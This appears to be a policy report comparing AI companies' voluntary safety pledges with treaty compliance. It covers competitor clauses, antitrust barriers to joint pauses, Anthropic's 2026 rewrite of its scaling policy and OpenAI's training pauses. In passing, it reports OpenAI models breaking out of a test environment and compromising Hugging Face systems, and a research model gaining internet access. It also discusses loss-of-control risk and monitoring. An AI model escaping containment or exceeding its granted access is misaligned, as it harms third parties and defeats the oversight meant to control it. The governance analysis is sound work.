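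This is the weakest of the three accusations because it rests on an inference, though a reasonable one. The sentence Gallagher quotes from the framework also promises to evaluate a model without saying that the results will be published before launch. If Google ran the additional tests, it may have complied in full. It is also somewhat unclear whether a new mode of an old model counts as an update, although a score that nearly triples is hard to describe as anything but a material increase in performance. Incapacity is an implausible explanation, since Google is one of the world's richest companies and had the documentation ready a week later. The delay in disclosure was convenient for Google, and outsiders can't investigate it any further. Chayes and Chayes would recommend more transparency, and here they would probably be right.

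In all three cases, the accused company interpreted its own text and decided that the release could go ahead. States also interpret treaties in their own favor, but the other parties can object, and some treaties have a tribunal. Rival companies have no comparable right to object when OpenAI interprets its own framework.

### Why the record is only middling

Comparing this record with that of treaties takes care, because nobody has a reliable compliance rate for treaties in general, as Chayes and Chayes admitted, and the White House scores count silence as failure. But the Seoul promise to publish a document can be checked without guesswork, and ten of the sixteen companies kept it, a lower rate than treaty scholars usually describe as normal.

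Depth explains why navies struggled with the limits of the Washington treaty, but it doesn't seem to explain many of the AI companies' failures, which were on easy pledges like publishing a framework or offering a reward for bug reports. A few of the AI pledges were deep, such as the promises to stop. Nobody has caught a company breaking one of those, but the leading companies have been removing or qualifying them.

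A better explanation is that the companies never had to choose their commitments carefully. States are selective about treaties because negotiating them takes years and breaking them is at least embarrassing. The White House commitments were short and vague, with no monitor and no penalty. A company that expects no penalty has little reason to check beforehand whether it can keep a promise. Selection produces high compliance only among parties that mind being caught, so a record this uneven suggests that many signatories in 2023 and 2024 weren't very worried about it.

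Sixteen very different businesses signed the same White House text, and Wang and colleagues point out that some of the commitments hardly suited the companies that made them, such as protecting model weights for a company that mostly doesn't build models. The same promise can also be deeper for one company than for another. Much of the text probably described what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing, but it may have required something new from Palantir or Salesforce. If so, the companies with the best scores had the least to change, as the depth critique would lead us to expect, even though overall compliance is far from high. Without evidence of what each company was doing before it signed, this is only a plausible guess.

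The frameworks may yet produce the kind of record the critics had in mind. Unlike the White House commitments, they are documents that each company writes for itself and can revise whenever a promise becomes inconvenient. If companies keep weakening their promises to match what they already do, their compliance rate will rise without any of them becoming more careful.

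## What changes when the parties are companies?

Treaty scholars expect a party to choose its promises carefully and then mostly keep them. AI companies have neglected small promises and rewritten large ones, so at least part of the theory must fit them badly. The managerial half should fit best, because some of it began as research on companies. The works that Downs and colleagues listed as managerial include a study by Keith Hawkins of how pollution officers treat polluters, one by Arora and Cason of firms that joined a voluntary American program to cut toxic emissions, and an article by the political scientist John Scholz on when friendly enforcement works. Scholz's argument, however, relies on punishment far more than its inclusion suggests.

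### Scholz's lenient inspector

Regulators often go easy on firms that seem cooperative. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, asked why those firms don't take advantage of it. He started from two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and its regulator settled on a change to the production process that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, and for less money. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years and ended up installing the smallest device it legally could. Scholz used these cases, along with some hypothetical figures, to set out what a firm might pay each year:

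| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | $2 million | $4 million |
| Firm evades | $1 million | $3 million |

The game between the firm and the agency is a prisoner's dilemma, like the tariff model. The firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does. The agency is tempted too, because it gets the largest cut in pollution, 125 tons a year, by being strict with a firm that has already cooperated. If the firm evades and the agency is strict, the firm pays $3 million and pollution falls by 75 tons, whereas cooperation by both would cost the firm $2 million and cut pollution by 100 tons.

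The agency can solve this problem by being lenient with firms that complied the year before and strict with firms that evaded. Under this policy, a firm that evades for one year saves $1 million, but if it complies the next year, it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion is therefore worthwhile only if the firm values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. The threshold is the same for a firm that the agency is already punishing, since returning to compliance would cost it an extra $1 million in the first year and save it $1 million in every later year.

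Scholz concluded that cooperation depends on three conditions. The agency must be quick to punish and quick to forgive. The firm must care enough about future dealings with the agency. The rules and penalties must leave the firm better off cooperating than fighting. The weight a firm gives to the future depends on its cost of capital and its chance of facing the agency again. Scholz put this weight at 0.8 for an average American corporation, above the threshold of 0.5.

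Whether companies comply depends heavily on the threat of punishment. Scholz cited Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience with American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, about 5 percent will always disobey, and the other 75 percent will obey only if the threat to punish the 5 percent is convincing.

Scholz also made a version of the depth critique, twelve years before Downs and colleagues did. In another of his examples, a firm cooperates if it gives the future a weight above 0.67. When the cost of cooperating rises from $9,400 to $9,550, the threshold rises to 0.92, and an average corporation with a weight of 0.8 stops cooperating. At $9,800, cooperating costs the firm as much as fighting, so no weight on the future makes it worthwhile. Scholz inferred that every firm has a level of voluntary compliance beyond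 which the agency can't expect cooperation. This limit is very similar to the ceiling on tariff cuts, and Scholz would fit the enforcement school at least as well as the managerial one.

Managerial writers on treaties could borrow the idea of a friendly inspector from studies like this, but not the threat of prosecution that backs the inspector up, because no agency regulates states. Agencies do regulate companies, but unless a law covers a safety pledge, no inspector can prosecute a company for breaking it or offer leniency in return for keeping it.

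### How the assumptions change

Each of the assumptions behind the treaty argument looks different when the party is an AI company.

| What the theory assumes | For a state | For an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The party chooses its commitments | It bargains with other states over the text | It often writes the text alone |
| It acts as a single player | Roughly true of a government | Executives, directors, investors and staff may want different things |
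| The game has mixed motives | True of tariffs and arms | True of promises to pause, less so of guarding model weights |
| A breach hurts the other parties | Exporters lose sales, or neighbors feel less safe | The public bears most of the risk |
| Everyone who matters has signed | Sometimes | Some rivals have promised nothing |
| The party expects a long future | States rarely disappear | Companies fail, merge or fall behind |
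| Others can detect a breach | Inspections and reports help | The company holds most of the evidence |
| Somebody can punish a breach | Mainly the other parties | Courts, regulators, customers and investors, but hardly rivals |
| The text stays put | Changing it usually takes the others' consent | A company can revise its own framework alone |
| The past provides a baseline | Often years of data | A few years of fast-changing practice |

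The most important change may be in who a breach hurts. Exporters hurt by a broken trade treaty complain to their own government. When an AI company skips a promised safeguard against biological weapons, it puts members of the public at risk, most of whom have never heard of the pledge. Rival companies may lose some customers if skipping the safeguard lets the offender launch early. They may also gain customers who leave the offender once the breach becomes public, or an excuse to relax their own safeguards. Rivals have some reason to police safety pledges, since a disaster could bring strict rules for the whole industry, but their reasons are much weaker than those exporters have to police a tariff.

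Companies also have shorter and less certain futures than states. Scholz gave a corporation a weight on the future of 0.8, below the 0.95 that Downs and colleagues gave their states, and an AI company may be less patient than that. If it starts from 0.8 but sees only a 60 percent chance of being in business next year, its weight falls to 0.48. That is just below the threshold in Scholz's California example, so the company evades. Slow detection has a similar effect. Scholz calculated that a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.64 if an agency takes two years instead of one to find out what a firm did. He and a coauthor also found that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law, which is worrying in an industry as competitive as AI.

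A company is also harder to treat as a single actor. In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon applied compliance theory to both states and firms and urged researchers to study the inner workings of both. The executive who approves a launch may get the credit and leave before any penalty arrives, and a fine comes out of the shareholders' money. The law can address this by punishing individuals. Zaelke and Higdon point out that a corporation's officers, directors and employees can go to prison, even though the corporation can't.

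Employees may disagree with their employer about safety. In July 2026, senior staff from several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. A model that gives each company a single set of payoffs can't represent employees who take part in the race but want someone to stop it.

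Companies are subject to a higher authority, the government, and this works in the pledges' favor. According to Zaelke and Higdon, deterrence requires a party to believe that others will probably detect a breach, that the response will be swift and predictable, and that it will include an appropriate sanction. They think a suitable fine takes back the violator's gain and adds an amount for the seriousness of the offense. A government can detect and punish a company's breach far more easily than states can detect and punish each other's. It can also take a product off the market, which may hurt a company more than a fine, just as detention in port hurt tanker operators more than fines did.

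Downs and colleagues noted that European integration gained much of its enforcement by making European law part of its members' domestic law. Companies are already subject to domestic law, so in principle a company could make a deeper promise than a state could and expect a court to enforce it. But a pledge doesn't become enforceable just because the company that made it is subject to the law in other ways.

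### Why rivals make poor enforcers

A state can punish a breach by withdrawing the benefits it gave under the treaty. An AI company could likewise respond to a rival's weak safeguards by dropping its own. This might work commercially, because it would remove the rival's head start, but the public would then face two poorly tested models instead of one. Mitchell's worry about innocent parties applies more strongly here, because most of the danger would fall on people who made no promise. Some companies have nonetheless in effect announced such retaliation in advance, by writing a clause into their frameworks that lets them lower their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

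A company acting alone has milder options, such as criticizing the offender in public or refusing to share safety research with it. Criticism may not hurt the offender much, and withholding safety research could make its models more dangerous.

The leading companies could impose a stronger penalty jointly, for example by agreeing to shut an offender out of shared testing or to stop supplying it with computing power. But an agreement like that between competitors might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust statute, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking whether they had a good purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

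Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to four versions of a scheme in which AI companies stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- A company that pauses on its own, with no understanding between it and its rivals, runs little legal risk.
- Companies that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk, because a court could treat the contract as a plain restriction of output.
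- Companies that each promise a shared auditor to pause when any one of them fails may run a similar risk. They could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion.
- Companies that pause because a law requires it don't violate antitrust law.

Antitrust law therefore lets a company pause on its own, which competition discourages, but creates legal risk for an agreement between companies that might make a pause practical. This is a problem in a mixed-motive game, where the companies' interests partly align and partly conflict.

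Consumers have already tried to use the law in this way. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself.

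The suit may well fail, because four public statements fall short of a contract. Felstead notes that courts have declined to treat tacit coordination between rivals as a violation of Section 1. But private plaintiffs, as well as the government, can bring these cases, so a sympathetic administration wouldn't remove the risk.

The administration is not very sympathetic either. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill at one stage earlier in the year. AI companies have also sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*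 describes. The administration suspects that the leading companies want protection from competitors more than they want safety.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Any guidance would have to come partly from the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

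The companies may be exaggerating the obstacle posed by antitrust law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is plausible for joint testing or technical standards. But the enforcement school would want companies to agree to hold back products and to punish any company that doesn't, and such cooperation is the most exposed to antitrust law. Until that changes, a company that breaks a safety pledge has little reason to fear punishment by its rivals.

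### Keeping, breaking or revising

In the tariff model, a state can either comply or cheat. A company that wrote its own pledge can also change the text. The model below adds this option. It is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company has promised to hold back new models for extra safety tests. The depth of the pledge, *d*, is the number of weeks of delay it requires beyond what the company would have accepted anyway, and *c*(*d*) is the cost of that delay. If the company breaks the pledge, someone proves the breach with probability *q*. The company then pays a legal penalty, *L*, and loses *M* as customers and investors leave. It also expects to lose *P* from its rivals' response, since they can act without proof. If the company revises the pledge instead, it loses *r* through bad publicity, unhappy staff and awkward questions from regulators.

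The company keeps the pledge as written only if doing so costs no more than either alternative:

*c*(*d*) ≤ min[*q*(*L* + *M*) + *P*, *r*]

Suppose each week of delay costs the company $100 million, with *q* = 0.5, *L* = $1 million, *M* = $200 million and *P* = 0. Breaking the pledge then costs half of $201 million on average, or $100.5 million. If the company can't revise the pledge, it will keep it through a delay of up to about one week. If it can revise the pledge for $50 million, it will accept a delay of only half a week, because a longer delay would cost more than the revision.

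| Case | Expected cost of breaking | Cost of revising | Longest delay the pledge survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision possible | $100.5 million | – | About 1 week |
| Cheap revision | $100.5 million | $50 million | Half a week |
| Cheap revision, fine of $1 billion | $600 million | $50 million | Half a week |
| Cheap revision, certain detection | $201 million | $50 million | Half a week |
| Expensive revision, fine of $1 billion | $600 million | $700 million | 6 weeks |

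Raising the fine to $1 billion makes breaking the pledge about six times as expensive, but it changes nothing while revision stays cheap, because the company would revise the pledge rather than break it. Better monitoring doesn't help either. Even if outsiders detect every breach, the company still revises after half a week. Heavier penalties and greater transparency are the main remedies of the two schools of treaty theory, and both fail here because they apply only to a company that leaves its pledge unchanged and then breaks it.

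In Scholz's model, raising fines by the same amount for every firm doesn't make cooperation more attractive. The incentive to cooperate depends on how much less a firm pays if it does. Likewise, a penalty protects a pledge only if it leaves the firm better off keeping the pledge than choosing any alternative, including a lawful one.

Penalties matter again when a framework is hard to revise, as the last row of the table shows. For instance, a framework could require three months' notice before any weaker version takes effect. A company trying to avoid a one-week delay would then gain nothing by revising, so the size of the fine would again affect its decision.

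Revising a pledge is cheap only if people forgive a rewritten promise more readily than a broken one. Anyone can see a published revision, while somebody has to prove a breach. So if customers and investors reacted to a weakened promise as strongly as to a proven breach, revising would cost the company $200 million, about twice the expected cost of breaking the pledge, and it would do better to cheat quietly. People sometimes have good reason to forgive a revision, since safety science changes and a framework that nobody could update would soon be useless. But a company can give the same explanation for a revision that merely saves it money.

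Cheap revision also affects what companies promise. Suppose a company is considering a pledge to pause for ten weeks if its models become dangerous, and it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this will happen. Pausing would cost $1 billion, but the company knows it can revise the pledge for $50 million. The pledge therefore has an expected cost of only $10 million, and the company will make it if the good publicity is worth more than that. Downs and colleagues expected weak enforcement to produce shallow treaties. When companies can rewrite their own promises, weak enforcement can instead lead them to make deep pledges and drop them when they are about to take effect.

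The model simplifies a lot. If extra testing prevents a ruinous accident, or if a company's leaders value safety for its own sake, the company's net loss from a delay is smaller than its lost sales. A flagrant breach is easier to prove than a small one, so *q* probably rises with *d*. The loss from a week's delay also varies. It is larger if a rival launches a comparable AI model that week, and the rival may never have promised to wait.

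## Can competitors who made no pledge undo it?

If a company holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one, the company loses money and the public may be no safer. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop. The reasoning is sound for only some dangers, and its strength also depends on how far behind the rivals are and what they have pledged.

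### The replacement argument

The argument goes like this:

1. A company tests a new model, finds it dangerous and holds it back.
2. Many of the people who would have used it turn to a rival's model with similar abilities.
3. The rival spends the extra revenue on computing power and researchers, so its next model is better.
4. The company that waited falls behind. It can no longer study the most advanced models, and lawmakers and other developers pay less attention to it.
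5. If the rival has weaker safeguards, the public may end up in more danger than if the company had gone ahead.

Countries outside a treaty seldom threaten its members' survival the way competitors can threaten an AI company's. A company that stops selling its best product may soon be unable to pay for the next one. A country that stays out of a clean-air agreement may attract a few factories, but it doesn't endanger any member's survival, and the members can tax its exports. Fishing agreements are a closer comparison because outside boats can catch the fish that members leave in the sea, but the members still survive as states and raise money in other ways.

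Suppose a company withholds a model, and every use of that model would have carried the same small risk. If rivals supply a share *s* of the withheld use, and each use of a rival's model is *k* times as risky as a use of the company's own, then the share of the intended risk reduction that remains is 1 − *s*·*k*.

| Share rivals supply (*s*) | Relative risk per use (*k*) | Risk reduction that survives |
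|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 55 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 percent |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20 percent |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −20 percent |

In the last row, the company's restraint makes the world more dangerous. If rivals supply 80 percent of the withheld use, this happens whenever their models are more than 1.25 times as risky per use. The share rivals would supply and the relative risk of their models are both hard to estimate, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to overestimate them.

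The formula leaves out time. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for four months. Everyone then has four more months to prepare for the new capability. If the company pauses for nine months, the rival gets there first, and the capability is delayed by only six months. A leader's pause can therefore delay a capability by up to the length of its lead, provided its rivals don't speed up when they see the opening. They might also slow down, if they were rushing mainly to keep up with the leader.

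### Where the argument fails

The formula works only if risk rises with use and a rival's use replaces the company's own. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined several kinds of risk and found that a rival's weak safeguards rarely make a company's own safeguards pointless.

Accidents are a clear example. A chatbot may give bad medical advice or help someone plan a suicide, and the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Replacement hardly matters when a company is deciding whether to keep the safeguards on a chatbot it already sells, because someone who gets careful advice from that chatbot isn't harmed by a careless one he doesn't use. So *s* is close to zero unless the safeguards annoy customers so much that they leave. Replacement does matter if the company withdraws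 its chatbot, since some users may switch to a worse one.

The argument is also weak for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1 percent chance of causing this. A second such model would roughly double the risk (to 1.99 percent, if the two chances are independent). The rival would probably train its model anyway, so a company that doesn't train its own removes nearly all of the 1 percent risk that its model would have posed. Two escaped models might also exchange code or make each other's behavior worse.

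Some of the danger also arises before a model has customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that pauses such tests doesn't immediately lose users to a rival, although it may lose some later if the pause delays its next model.

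The argument is much stronger for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, and he has a strong reason to look for one. Even here, Williams and colleagues point out, a company can drop its safeguards without adding to the danger only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing by using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since combining models with different strengths can do more harm than using either alone. Criminals may also just use the most famous chatbot instead of looking for one with fewer safeguards.

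### Competitor clauses

Several companies have nevertheless put the replacement argument into their safety frameworks. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published a framework, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Wording | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Weaker safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
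| OpenAI | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Weaker safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | "other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Weaker security for a model that can do little more than those already available |
| Meta | "would not occur without this particular model" | A model counts as critical only if a disaster depends on it |
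| Microsoft | "over and above currently available tools and information" | A comparison with existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | A comparison that might include other companies' models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI plainly reserved the right to lower safeguards they had promised. Microsoft and Amazon may have meant little more than that a model isn't dangerous for repeating publicly available information. Meta's wording could matter more than it seems to, because it makes the comparison with what is already available part of the threshold itself. Meta could therefore conclude that a model never became critical, and it would then have no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce.

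These clauses are newer than the frameworks. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. It adopted the broader wording in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first frameworks and added one in 2025, although Google DeepMind deleted its broadest sentence that September.

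The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their limits if another power's shipbuilding threatened their security. Similarly, under a competitor clause in an AI safety pledge, a company that made no pledge can release its rivals from theirs. States could at least count one another's battleships, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a competitor clause's condition has been met.

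OpenAI attached more conditions than Anthropic did. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and admit publicly that it is making the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to show that it is. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the American government for regulation.

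### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these is very hard to establish, and that the frameworks don't explain how companies would do it.

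Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a safety threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't tell whether the model needed stronger safeguards, despite having complete access to it, so it applied them as a precaution. A company would know far less about a rival's model, because the rival's public statements may be incomplete or exaggerated and its tests may be different.

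Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A rival may keep them secret so that attackers can't study them, and some, such as removing dangerous material before training, don't show in the model's answers. Companies also lack good ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025, and such tests would help if they became routine.

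The mistakes that matter are overestimating a rival's model and underestimating its safeguards, because either one will make a company think it has permission to weaken its own safeguards. Competitive pressure encourages both mistakes. More transparency would clearly help companies judge a rival's model and safeguards, but it would help less with the question that depends on what terrorists know and how models interact.

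Even perfect information wouldn't stop standards from slipping. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One is a sudden collapse, in which one developer drops its safeguards, the others follow to keep their customers, and the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the offender, but its safeguards could still become very weak.

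The slower way is harder to notice. Suppose six companies each weaken their safeguards once, and each time total risk rises by 5 percent, which the company responsible thinks is too small to matter. Total risk then rises by about 34 percent (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). Williams and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example from liability law. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to make him fatally ill. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that the man would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five owners liable.

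Companies in other industries rarely justify lower safety standards by pointing to a less safe competitor. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Anthropic removed its clause in its February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which it was still using to rate models in September 2026, though it had announced in August that it would revise the framework. OpenAI had also written in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on its compliance with European law, that it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework. The other four companies' wording dates from 2025. The same idea remains in the conditional promises to pause that the Future of Life Institute's panel criticized.

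### How Anthropic gave up its promise to stop

The version of Anthropic's safety framework that took effect in May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised from the start to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

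Anthropic replaced that promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and blamed a "collective action problem." The company argued that total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so the promise was never tested under the conditions in which Anthropic expected it to fail.

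In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but this didn't prove they were dangerous, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward growth and competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible."

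The post also shows how unfinished the old pledge was. Anthropic had described the safeguards for its near-term models in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, so the most demanding part of the pledge was a promise to meet a standard it hadn't yet written. The company said it could have kept the pledge by writing an easy standard, but decided that this would betray the pledge's purpose. It deserves credit for that decision, a rare case of a company openly rejecting the tactic that the depth critique warns about.

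Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and some of these reports require outside review. It handles California's legal requirements in a separate document.

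A few promises to delay remain, in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at first as those able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
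- If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the most likely situation. Suppose four companies are close to building such a model, three of them careful and one reckless, and Anthropic has no clear lead. The first promise doesn't apply without a clear lead, and the second applies only if every competitor is careful. One reckless company is therefore enough to keep the second promise from applying, even if that company has never signed anything.

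The rewrite also changed the default. Under the old clause, Anthropic had to stop unless it could show that a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in which case it could lower its own. Now it may continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or that all of them are careful. Companies know so little about one another's models that such evidence will usually be lacking either way, so the default will usually decide whether Anthropic continues. In return, Anthropic must now publish what it knows about its rivals if it relies on their conduct to justify a high level of risk. If that argument plays a major role, the decision also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

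Anthropic has since softened the tone a little. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix doesn't require it. That may be sincere, but every company has always been free to pause.

### Two explanations and the critics' reply

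People at Anthropic have explained the decision in different ways. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described pressure inside the company to declare that its systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

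The two explanations imply different remedies. If Kaplan is right, a rule that binds all the leading developers would solve most of the problem. Karnofsky's worry would remain under such a rule if each company still tested its own models and stood to lose from a bad result. Independent testers would help with that, but they would do little for a company whose rivals are not bound by any rule. Gallagher wants both outside verification and outside standards, and thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, since investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate much restraint.

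The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* treats Anthropic's argument as serious but says it "proves less than it first appears to prove." If competition makes a voluntary stop unreliable, the essay argues, somebody else should have the authority to order one, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. The essay also concedes that fixed thresholds may be too rigid for a technology that develops so unevenly, and that weak regulators could produce safety only on paper.

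The critics are right about this, and Anthropic largely agrees. It wrote in the new policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers. It is harder to say what a company should do until such bodies exist, but Anthropic's own record gives some reason to doubt the replacement argument. The company reported that it had introduced its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Some companies also built similar filters against biological weapons. If Anthropic's example contributed to this, its restraint made rivals' models safer and lowered *k*. Government pressure may also have mattered, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the replacement argument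 should still account for rivals that adopted similar measures.

The appendix also fits the replacement argument badly in one respect. Its promises to delay concern models that could greatly speed up AI research, and loss of control is among the main dangers of such models. A rival's recklessness does least to excuse a company's own when the risk is of this kind. Anthropic's best reply is that if it fell behind, it would lose influence and the chance to study the most advanced models. This could well be true, but it's a prediction about how much good Anthropic will do by staying in front, which is much harder to check than a promise to stop.

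### OpenAI's pauses

A company can hold back on its own despite competition, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some of its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On August 7, it decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

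OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. When it resumed, it trained its frontier models without live internet access and had a system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

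These pauses were costly. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no total. It also estimated that monitoring its models took extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models used. No court or regulator had ordered the pauses, the security measures or the monitoring.

Some of OpenAI's precautions did follow from a pledge, though. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had promised safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reached the Critical level. It applied its strictest security to Astra before it was sure the model had reached that level. Six months earlier, with GPT-5.3-Codex, it had read the same framework in the way that required fewer safeguards. The wording hadn't changed in the meantime, but OpenAI's models had broken into another company's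 systems, so that incident probably explains more of the added caution than the pledge does.

OpenAI was also under pressure. The models had compromised its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and any company would stop to repair a security flaw like that. Lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Employees had resigned and former researchers had issued warnings that spread widely, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In the enforcement school's model, it doesn't matter who imposes a penalty, so angry employees and a threatened law both count.

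The loss to competitors was probably small too. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, along with stronger safeguards for its release. By September 11, Astra was on the market, and Siddiqui reported that it was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Since OpenAI was turning customers away, it probably hadn't lost many to rivals. The training pauses also delayed future models but left current ones available, so users had little reason to leave.

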